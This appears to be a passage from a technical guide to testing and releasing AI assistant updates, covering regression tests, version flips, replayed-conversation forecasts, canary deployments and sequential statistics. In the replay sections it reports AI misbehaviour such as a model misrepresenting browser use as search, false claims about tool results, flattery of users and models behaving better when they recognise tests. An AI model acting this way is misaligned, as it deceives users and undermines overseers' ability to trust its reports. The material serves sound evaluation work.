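| Weight edit | Minutes to calculate, then a full test and release | Often misses rewordings and consequences | Can damage other knowledge and reasoning, especially after many edits | Load an earlier checkpoint and lose later edits |

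As with the instruction about invoice dates, a patch limits the harm until the next training batch. If it stays in place after that, it can interfere with other patches. It also hides the fault, because customers stop complaining once the prompt line works, and the next batch of feedback contains no sign that the weights are still wrong. The engineers should therefore save the original failed conversations and run them on each new version with the patch removed. If the new version answers correctly, they can delete the patch. If they keep it, they should record why. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) describes two other useful practices. Its system tests each prompt patch on failures that it did not use to write the patch, and it replaces an old rule of the same type instead of adding another.

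For emergencies, the evidence favours a filter when the harm is serious and easy to recognise, because a filter doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The filter should fail safely, for example by passing the customer to a person. A prompt line is better when users need a correct answer immediately, and a retrieved correction suits a fact that matters in only a few conversations. Weight edits are a poor choice because they need the same release process as a new checkpoint and are harder to undo than the other patches. This holds even if larger models tolerate edits better than the tested models, which had at most 14 billion parameters, as they may.

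The shop should add the prompt line today and move the rule into its retrieved documents once the search reliably retrieves it for questions about earbuds but not for questions about jumpers. A filter is worth adding only if wrong refund promises do more harm than losing the good answers it would block.

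## Tests before release: comparing versions on saved and replayed conversations

Before releasing a changed assistant, engineers need to compare it with the current one, whether they added a line to the system prompt or trained new weights. They usually compare average scores on a set of test cases, but the average can rise even when many answers get worse.

### Losses behind a higher average

Suppose a developer runs both versions on 1,000 saved requests, and accuracy rises from 80% to 83%.

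| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Across 1,000 cases, the new version fixes 80 wrong answers and loses 50 right ones. The negative flip rate, the share of all cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, is therefore 5%. If losing a right answer does more than 1.6 times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good, the new version is worse despite its higher average.

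Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced this measure for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training*. Later papers sometimes divide by a different total, so their figures aren't always comparable. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the 800 cases that the old version got right, which gives 6.25%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a measure of the share of the new version's errors that occur on cases the old version got right. In this example it is 50 out of 170, or 29%.

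Some flips happen by chance. Yan and colleagues describe two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5%. Developers can reduce such flips by penalising the new model for departing from the old one, especially on examples the old one got right. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% and raised the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

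Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, applied a similar idea to language models. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 and fine-tuned both for the same task, accuracy on one test rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers were negative flips. They then trained an adapter to imitate the new model where the adapter's own next word was correct and the old model where it wasn't. Negative flips fell to 6.1%, and accuracy rose to 79.5%. The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such case negative flips rose slightly.

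### Why single runs mislead

A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so some flips are noise. If both versions get a case right 90% of the time, one run of each will show a negative flip 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). On 1,000 such cases, a developer who compared a model with itself would count about 90 negative flips and 90 fixes. Running the old version twice is therefore an easy way to estimate how many flips to expect from noise.

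Running each test question only once also makes a model look more reliable than it is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, and every model answered each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues used the six answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a family four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

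Small differences between models become large ones on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. An engineer can't distinguish the two from a single run. Among the 12 best models, most families with a failure had only one failing question, so an engineer who retests only the bookkeeper's original invoice could easily miss a failure on a nearly identical one. The results exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

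Differences between versions can also disappear when a test is repeated. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports two gaps between model versions, only one of which remained when the researchers repeated the test about a day later.

Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) measured how much a single run misses by asking Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Judged against these repeated runs, a comparison of one run per version missed 42% of the questions whose results had changed, and 25% of the changes it found were noise. However, the rule for counting a question as changed across the repeated runs was lenient. Under that rule, 270 questions were worse with Llama 3.1, but when Cacioli shuffled the version labels, which removes any real difference, the count was still at least 229 in about one shuffle in 20.

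Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used a stricter standard. They asked three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a significance test corrected for the number of questions. With shuffled labels, this method found no changes.

| Update | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
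|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Hard mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

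GPT-5.5 had a higher average on all three tests but was reliably worse on 5% to 8% of the questions. The share is probably smaller for everyday requests, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

Whether a regression matters can also depend on how the answer is used. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.9-point loss on following instructions shrank to 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A person might not notice such differences, but a program that expects a fixed format could stop working.

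A developer could try to avoid negative flips by sending risky requests back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested this on small open models, using measures such as the new model's confidence to choose the riskiest 10% of requests. No measure worked for every task and update. Sending requests back also loses some of the new version's improvements, so only one of the three updates they describe in detail had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points of accuracy. The developer would also have to keep both versions running.

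### Turning corrections into permanent test cases

Engineers can also turn the failed conversations they save when patching a fault into permanent test cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, including those users reported. The pass rate on these regression tests should be close to 100%, so that any drop is a warning. Harder tasks belong in a separate set until the model passes them reliably.

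For the misread invoice, the engineers would save everything that affected the answer, including the bookkeeper's request, the invoice with names and account numbers removed, the system prompt and any retrieved documents. They would also record that a correct answer must give 3 April as the due date, in any wording or layout. Anthropic suggests checking that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer, and that at least one known answer passes. If a strong model fails a test every time over many runs, the test is probably wrong.

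Besides the original invoice, the test set needs an American one with the same digits, because an assistant that read every date in the British order would pass on the original alone. It also needs an invoice with the month in words, where the assistant should answer without asking for clarification. Each case needs several runs, because an assistant with an intermittent fault can pass a single run by luck.

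A change to any part of the system can bring an old fault back. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running the set automatically after changes to the model, prompts or search ranking, and after major updates to the documents. The tests are meant to find broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal, and don't require identical wording.

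Language models can write test cases quickly, but somebody has to check what each case treats as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) planted faults in past changes to software projects and had language models write tests for the changed code. For 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, the tests required the faulty behaviour, and most of these faults survived to the end of the project history. An engineer who saved the assistant's current answer as the correct one could make the same mistake with the invoice.

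The engineers should also keep some cases out of training, for example by training on some variants of the invoice and testing on others.

### Replaying recent conversations

A regression test set only covers faults that somebody already knows about. To find new ones, developers can run the candidate on ordinary conversations.

A shadow test runs the new version on copies of live requests, so it covers what people are asking today and shows whether the new version is fast enough. However, the developer has to wait for requests to arrive and pay for two answers to each one copied. A replay test on saved conversations can run overnight and be repeated, but the documents and tools used for the original answers may have changed. Both tests normally stop after one answer, because the user's next message was a reply to the old version's answer.

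The most detailed public account of a replay test is OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes a method called Deployment Simulation. It estimates how often a candidate will misbehave once people are using it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, explain the steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, and remove the old answer and everything after it.
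2. Have the candidate write a new answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grading model check each answer for every tracked behaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of answers that show a behaviour is the forecast for it.
5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

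The last step makes the developer accountable, because its published forecast can turn out to be wrong. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content, claims to be working in the background, and false statements about what a tool had returned.

OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance, filing a first set on March 6, 2026. After the model came out, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use this second set. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

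### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurred in 10 of every 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The largest errors were mostly around a factor of 10, though one reached 21. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
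|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Invented facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, false statements about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted that increase almost exactly. It also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, but they increased.

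Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of forbidden content over three updates, which gave 27 rates to compare. Thirteen of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. In three of their six misses, the difficult prompts showed no change because they drew no extremist content from any version. Difficult prompts can show how a model behaves in hard cases, but they are a poor guide to how often it behaves that way in ordinary use.

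The simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, and it did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, the no-change assumption is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those cases, and a developer can't know before release which cases they will be. The simulation is therefore more useful as a warning that something may change than as a precise estimate.

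The method's best-known discovery is calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in these ChatGPT conversations. An automatic search of simulated answers would have found it before release, which is encouraging, but this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour. The method later made its largest error on the same behaviour, predicting a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 when the real rate was 35.2.

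To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment again. Because the model and the requests were the same, any large difference from the observed rates had to come from the simulation. These differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was generating the answers through different software from the live product, a mismatch it has since corrected. Any developer can run this check by replaying the current version on its own conversations before trusting a replay of the candidate.

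Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% for six groups of conventional tests. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect a test, even in real use.

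### Agents and simulated tools

An agent can send messages, change files and spend money, so a shadow test with live tools isn't safe. If the bookkeeper's assistant could pay invoices, a shadow copy might pay the same supplier again, even though no user saw its answer. Blocking the tools prevents this, but then the agent can't continue, because its next step depends on what they return.

*Chronicle* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's recorded failure into a repeatable test. Engineers run the new code for the steps they want to check, and the system uses recorded results for the rest. On six recorded failures, these tests rejected every version without a fix and accepted every version with one. The method suits regression tests, but a candidate that takes a different route will soon make a call that the old version never made, and the recording has no result for it.

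Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model play the part of the tools. They replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate and GPT-5.4 producing the tool results. The simulator had four sources of help:

- The original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where the simulator could run commands.
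- A database of earlier tool calls and their results.
- Access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything.

To measure realism, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it. A judge that couldn't tell the sessions apart would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

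This shows only that the simulated results looked right to one judge. They could still be wrong, as when a simulated accounting system reports a believable balance that is completely wrong. The judge and the simulator were also the same model, and the team had tuned their instructions against each other over eight rounds. Stronger evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, where OpenAI found that rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. But those sessions came only from cases where the team had a full copy of the code, and most companies' agents work with systems that are harder to copy.

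### What replay tests miss

Replay tests usually miss rare faults. OpenAI says the rarest faults its experiments can detect occur in about one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would have a 37% chance of containing no example of a fault that rare. A product that answered 100 million messages a day would produce the same fault 500 times a day. Small developers, who have fewer conversations to replay, can detect only much more common faults. If 3,000 replayed answers contain no example of a fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about one in 1,000. For dangerous faults such as misread prescriptions, developers still need test cases designed to cause them.

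The test also misses any fault in the sample that the grader doesn't recognise. For several behaviours, OpenAI's graders read the candidate's private reasoning, so the method would work less well if future models' reasoning became harder to follow.

The mix of requests also changes, because a more capable model attracts new uses and holidays or news events change what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that the rates for a single version often varied more from week to week than between one version and the next. This suggests testing on the most recent conversations, though changes to the system prompt may have caused some of the variation.

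Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can replay. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models. It also left out business accounts, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, every conversation with an attached file, so the sample would not have included the bookkeeper's invoice or anything like it. Outside researchers have even less access, but they can use public logs. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

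Finally, simulating a single answer can't show how users would respond to it. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in early experiments, but those forecasts don't measure whether people find the answers useful, ask again or leave. OpenAI's offline tests also failed to detect the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The developer has to release the new version to some users to learn how people react, usually starting with a canary deployment.

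## Randomised tests on live users: canary deployments and A/B tests

Canary deployments follow mostly the same procedure as A/B tests, such as those Amazon ran on Alexa and Cursor ran on its coding models. Both compare users of the new version with a randomly chosen control group that stays on the old one.

### How a canary works

When the engineers release the reworded instruction about invoice dates, they should assign each user to one version, rather than assigning each request separately, because one answer affects what the user asks next. Google warns that if the new version handles a user's first request and the old version handles the second, the new version's answer can distort the control group's results.

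The control group has to run at the same time as the canary. If the engineers released the instruction to everyone on a Monday and compared the results with Sunday's, they would be comparing a working day with a weekend, when few bookkeepers ask about invoices.

Before the release, engineers choose what to measure and which results will stop it. Google recommends at most a dozen measures, starting with those that best reflect problems users would notice. Engineers need separate figures for each version, since a serious fault in a small canary hardly changes the overall error rate. The period they measure should also be no longer than the canary, since an hourly error count taken 30 minutes after the release would include errors from before it.

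Some results, such as a sharp rise in crashes, delays or blocked answers, should trigger an automatic rollback, while less clear ones can trigger an alert to an engineer. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content, which tracking answer length alone would have missed.

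If a faulty canary overloads servers that both groups share, both groups slow down and comparing them may show no difference, so engineers also need fixed limits on delays and errors. Google advises running one canary at a time because overlapping tests can affect each other. Anthropic had this problem in 2026, when two unrelated experiments made a bug in its coding tool harder to reproduce.

Evidence on how much harm canaries prevent is limited. The navigation company Waze estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that affect users (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). This estimate is for ordinary software rather than AI models.

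### When to give the new version to more users

If the canary looks safe, the developer gradually gives the new version to more users. The simplest way is to follow a fixed timetable. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) recommends starting this way, then moving to rules based on statistical power or risk.

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe a risk-based rule at LinkedIn, where the usual steps were 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users. They define the risk of a step as

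size of the change in a measure × share of users affected × share of users given the new version.

Suppose a new version lowers a measure by 4% for the quarter of users it affects. If 10% of users receive it, the risk is 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.1%. The risk rises to 0.25% at 25% of users and 0.5% at 50%. A company that tolerates a risk of 0.3% can therefore expand the release to 25% of users but not to 50%. The formula also sets minimum values for the share of users affected and the share receiving the new version, so that severe harm to a small group still counts.

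The rule checks the data daily and moves to the largest step that appears safe. When Xu and colleagues replayed it on 484 past experiments, it would have moved 58% of them beyond the 5% step after one day. With a week of data, it reached the same decision in every case. The replay shows that the rule is consistent, but not that those changes were harmless.

LinkedIn's settings would be too lenient for some language models. They allowed up to a 20% chance of expanding a version that was too risky, and only a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one, because the company had other ways to catch bad changes quickly. If the result was still unclear after seven days, the rule was to expand the release. On a service with a million conversations a day, a 1% canary handles 70,000 in a week. If none of them contains a particular fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that the fault occurs in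 fewer than about one in 23,000 conversations. That could still be too often if the fault is recommending a dangerous dose.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if engineers run it once. During a canary they want to check constantly, and each check is another chance for random variation to look like a fault. If they check after each of ten equal batches of data and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. With unlimited checks, they would eventually get a significant result even if the two versions were identical.

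Waiting until the end of the test to check the results avoids this problem, but a serious fault could then harm users for days. Sequential tests require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however often the engineers check.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) compared two ordinary tests with a sequential test in 100 simulations where both groups had identical versions. Each test was run after every pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. The ordinary tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, and the sequential test raised none.

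### The Netflix method

Lindon and colleagues developed their test for Netflix, which measures the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The average delay can miss a fault, because a new version could make most videos start slightly sooner and a few start very late. The test therefore compares all the delays.

For each version, it calculates the share of videos that started within one second, two seconds, and every other possible delay. This gives a curve for each version. It then draws a band around each curve, extending above and below it by

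0.85 × √((ln ln(*en*) + 0.8 ln(1612/*a*)) / *n*),

where *n* is the number of observations, *e* is about 2.718, and *a* is half the permitted chance of a false alarm, because there are two bands. As *n* grows, the bands form a confidence sequence. With a 5% limit on false alarms, there is at least a 95% chance that both true curves stay inside their bands for the whole test, so the engineers can check at any time.

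The test has two stopping rules:

- If the new version's band lies entirely below the old version's at any delay, fewer videos are starting within that time, and the engineers stop the release.
- If the bands show that the new version's curve is nowhere lower by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, the engineers accept the new version.

With 1,000 observations per group, each band extends 8.9 percentage points either way, compared with 4.7 for a band that is valid for only one check. If 80% of videos start within two seconds on the old version, the test would raise an alarm once the new version's share fell to about 62%. With 10,000 observations per group, a fall to 74% would trigger the alarm. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the test always ends by about 52,000 observations per group.

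In one Netflix canary, the test detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say that Netflix's existing method would have taken at least 30 minutes. Both examples are selected successes from a service with a huge number of events, so they don't show how often the test misses a fault. A developer could apply the same test to how long a language model takes to answer, but identifying wrong answers takes much longer.

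### Counting errors

Lindon and Malek describe a related test for counts of events, such as crashes or flagged answers. If two groups of equal size use equally good versions, the next event is equally likely to come from either group. This holds even when traffic rises or falls, because the change affects both groups alike.

Suppose *k* of the first *n* errors came from the new version. In the test's simplest form, the odds that the versions differ are

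2ⁿ / ((*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *k*)),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The test raises an alarm when the odds reach 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. Eight errors in a row from the new version would be enough, and so would 30 of the first 40. An ordinary test would raise an alarm after six in a row, which is too soon if the engineers check after every error.

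In 10,000 simulations with no real difference, this test raised 37 false alarms, compared with 654 for an ordinary test used repeatedly. At a large streaming company, it detected a bug affecting about 60% of devices in less than a second.

### How many conversations a test needs

Less obvious faults take much longer to detect. For a single planned check, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

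conversations, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new fault rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% significance level.

Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% requires about 3,800 conversations per group. On a service with a million conversations a day, a 1% canary reaches that number in about nine hours. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 in 10,000 requires about 392,000 conversations per group, which would take the same canary about 39 days. That is longer than the 32-day retraining interval in the earlier example, so the next version would be ready before the test ended.

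A larger canary gives results sooner but exposes more people to the new version. The table assumes that 500,000 people each have two conversations a day and that the control group is the same size as the canary.

| Share of users | People on the new version | Time to reach 392,000 conversations | Bad answers in the first hour if the new version spoils 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 39 days | 83 |
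| 5% | 25,000 | 7.8 days | 417 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 3.9 days | 833 |
| 50% | 250,000 | 19 hours | 4,167 |

A small canary doesn't reduce the total harm from the rare fault. Every canary in the table needs 392,000 conversations to detect it, and at one extra fault in 10,000, each would cause about 39 extra faults by then. A small canary does help with severe faults that the engineers notice within an hour, so it makes sense to start small, look for them, and expand quickly if there are none.

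Xu and colleagues similarly argue that if a change lowers revenue by 1%, testing it on 10% of users for two weeks would cost more than testing it on 50% for two days, and that at LinkedIn only the shorter, larger test would have detected the loss.

The estimate of 39 days may also be too low, because the 1% canary uses the same 5,000 people throughout. Someone who often uploads invoices will meet the same fault repeatedly, and those conversations aren't independent evidence. If conversations from the same person have a correlation of just 0.01, the time needed rises from 39 days to about 180, according to the formula for dependent reports. With 50% of users in the test, the correlation hardly changes the time needed.

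Comparing the canary with all the remaining users, instead of a control group of the same size, would cut the original 39 days to about 24. Adjusting for each user's earlier behaviour can also shorten the test. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) found that in Netflix software tests, this roughly halved the number of observations a sequential test needed. The adjustment works best when past behaviour is a good predictor of the outcome being measured, which is less likely for a rare wrong answer than for loading times.

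For the final A/B test, LinkedIn usually gave half its users the new version for at least a week. An even split gives the most precise comparison, and a full week includes people who visit only occasionally.

### What these tests miss in language models

Bad advice from a language model may not cause harm for weeks. Someone who relies on an assistant during a family dispute may be pleased with it throughout the test and regret following its advice a month later. LinkedIn sometimes kept about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month to look for slow effects. An AI developer could do the same, but those users would miss the new version's improvements. If the update fixes a dangerous fault, leaving people on the old version would be hard to defend.

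Many of the usual measures also reward pleasing answers. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users, its A/B test had favoured the new model. A longer test wouldn't have solved this if users kept giving the flattery good ratings. Developers should also have experts check a random sample of answers from both groups without knowing which version wrote them, and should block any release that fails this check, however good its ratings are. LinkedIn's risk rule treats large changes in either direction as a risk, because some apparent improvements had turned out to be harmful. Developers should likewise read the conversations when ratings jump by an unusually large amount.

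Users also bring very different tasks, and an average can hide a serious fault in one of them. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains an ambiguous date, and the new instruction is meant to reduce misread dates from 50% of those conversations to 25%. A 1% canary would include ten such conversations a day. If the engineers compare only those conversations, they need about 55 per group, which takes less than six days. If they count misread dates across all conversations, they need about 94,000 per group, which takes more than nine days.

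The engineers have to select these conversations by what the user asked or uploaded. The new version changes the answers, so selecting by the answer would make the groups differ. Even with the right selection, it would take more than a year to detect a rise from 2% to 3% in some other fault among conversations with ambiguous dates. For small groups of users, test cases written in advance are a better safeguard than a canary.

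### How companies have staged new models

Companies publish few details of how they stage model releases. In 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 was "slowly rolling out" to ChatGPT users, but the announcement gave no timetable or stopping rules.

SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reported on June 25 that, at the US government's request, OpenAI would first give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT-5.6 upgrade may be too powerful to launch*, these partners could initially use it only through the API, the interface for software developers. OpenAI released the model to the general public on July 9. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and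 forth".

A preview like this limits how many people can use a dangerous model, and expert partners may find problems that ordinary users would miss. But it isn't a randomised test, and the partners differ from the public and use the model for different work, so their results can't show whether a fault will become more common in ChatGPT. The developer still needs to run a canary among ordinary users afterwards.

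### Can an urgent fix skip the stages?

CrowdStrike makes security software that watches computers for attacks. It released new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike sent small updates about new kinds of attack to all customers at once, because attackers move quickly.

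On July 19, 2024, one of these small updates crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The withdrawal protected only computers that hadn't yet received the update. The number of Windows machines online didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

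CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that required the program to check a 21st piece of information when the program supplied only 20. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it. The success of four earlier updates of the same type had also made the company more confident in the new one, but none of them had used the broken part, so they were no evidence that it worked.

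A short canary would very probably have caught this fault, because affected computers crashed soon after receiving the update. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates to a canary group first, then to gradually larger groups with a waiting period after each. It has also given customers more control over when they receive the updates.

A developer with an urgent fix for a language model should therefore shorten the stages but not skip them. In the earlier prescription example, the assistant misread one prescription a day, causing £20,000 of harm on average, or about £830 an hour. Suppose the patch has a 1% chance of causing £500,000 of harm if everyone receives it at once. The expected harm from releasing it that way is £5,000, while a two-hour staged release adds at most about £1,700 of harm from the delay. If the stages would catch the failure before it did much damage, they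 are worth the delay unless the chance of failure is below about one in 300.

On the service with a million conversations a day, the engineers could test the patch on themselves for a few minutes, then release it to 1% of users for an hour and to 10% for the next hour. The first hour would provide about 420 conversations, enough to detect a rise in a common fault from 2% to about 6%. The second would provide about 4,200, enough to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. Neither stage could rule out a rare fault, so the engineers should keep a control group after the wider release and continue the sequential test.

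If the harm is too serious to wait even two hours, the developer can switch off the affected feature for everyone immediately. The developer can also return to a recent checkpoint without going through the stages, if the rest of the system still works with it, because users have already tested that version. Even a one-line patch still needs the stages if it is new, because users haven't tested it.

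## Deployed systems that learn from users on a schedule

Some companies follow a fixed schedule for collecting user feedback, updating the system, testing the result and releasing it, in some cases several times a day. Amazon, Cursor, Airbnb and Shopify have each published accounts of such systems.

### Alexa's table of corrected requests

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa was one of the first deployed systems to learn from users on a schedule. If Alexa heard a request for the band Imagine Dragons as "play maj and dragons", it couldn't find the artist. Many users then repeated the request more clearly, and from about 2019 Amazon used these second attempts to build a table that paired faulty requests with better wordings, without changing Alexa's speech and language models. When a new request matched a faulty one in the table, Alexa acted on the better wording without asking the user to confirm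 it.

To build the table, Ponnusamy and colleagues took three months of logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions in which consecutive requests were no more than 45 seconds apart. A session counted as a failure if the user interrupted Alexa, for example by saying "stop", or left after Alexa couldn't handle the request. Every other session counted as a success.

They modelled the sessions as a Markov chain in which each step is a request as Alexa understood it. The probability of a request depends only on the request before it, and is how often the one followed the other in the logs.

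In the paper's small example, three people try to play the album *Despicable Me*. One faulty request appears four times in their sessions. It is followed once by itself, once by each of two other requests, and once by failure, so each of these has a probability of 1/4. Repeating the request returns the user to the same point, so the other three outcomes end up with a probability of 1/3 each. Both of the other requests lead to "play despicable me", which succeeds. The faulty request therefore has a 2/3 chance of succeeding through "play despicable me" and no chance of succeeding directly, so the system adds that rewrite to the table. If a request already does better than any alternative, the system leaves it alone.

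In practice, three sessions would not have met Amazon's minimum number of customers and interactions. Amazon updated the table every day, and if two rewrites conflicted, it used the more recent one. It decided which rewrites to drop by comparing how often each request failed with and without the rewrite, using a Z-test (a standard test for a difference between two rates) at the 0.01 level.

Such a strict test rarely removes a good rewrite by accident, but it needs many uses to remove a bad one. If a rewrite raised the failure rate from 20% to 30%, Amazon would need about 250 uses with the rewrite and 250 without it to have a 50% chance of removing it. A harmful rewrite of a rare request could therefore stay in use for a long time.

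In an A/B test lasting over two weeks, rewriting requests reduced failures by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, 11.8 rewrites clearly helped for each one that clearly did harm, close to the ratio of 12.0 that annotators had estimated beforehand from 5,679 examples. One harmful rewrite changed a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" to "Carter Four". Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that this can happen when the logs include a period in which the original request usually failed and users settled for something similar.

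### When a fix changes the feedback

A successful rewrite also changed the feedback Alexa learned from next. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "play theme", a common mishearing of a request for Lorde's song "Team". Users rephrased the request, so the system learned to rewrite it. The request then succeeded, and in the logs "play theme" appeared to have worked without a rewrite. The system dropped the rewrite, the failures returned, and the cycle started again. A prompt patch can mislead a developer in the same way, by stopping the complaints that would show the weights are still wrong.

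Treating every rewrite as the user's own words would cause the opposite error. If a bad rewrite changed "play la da dee" to "play lady", the system would count the failure against a valid request.

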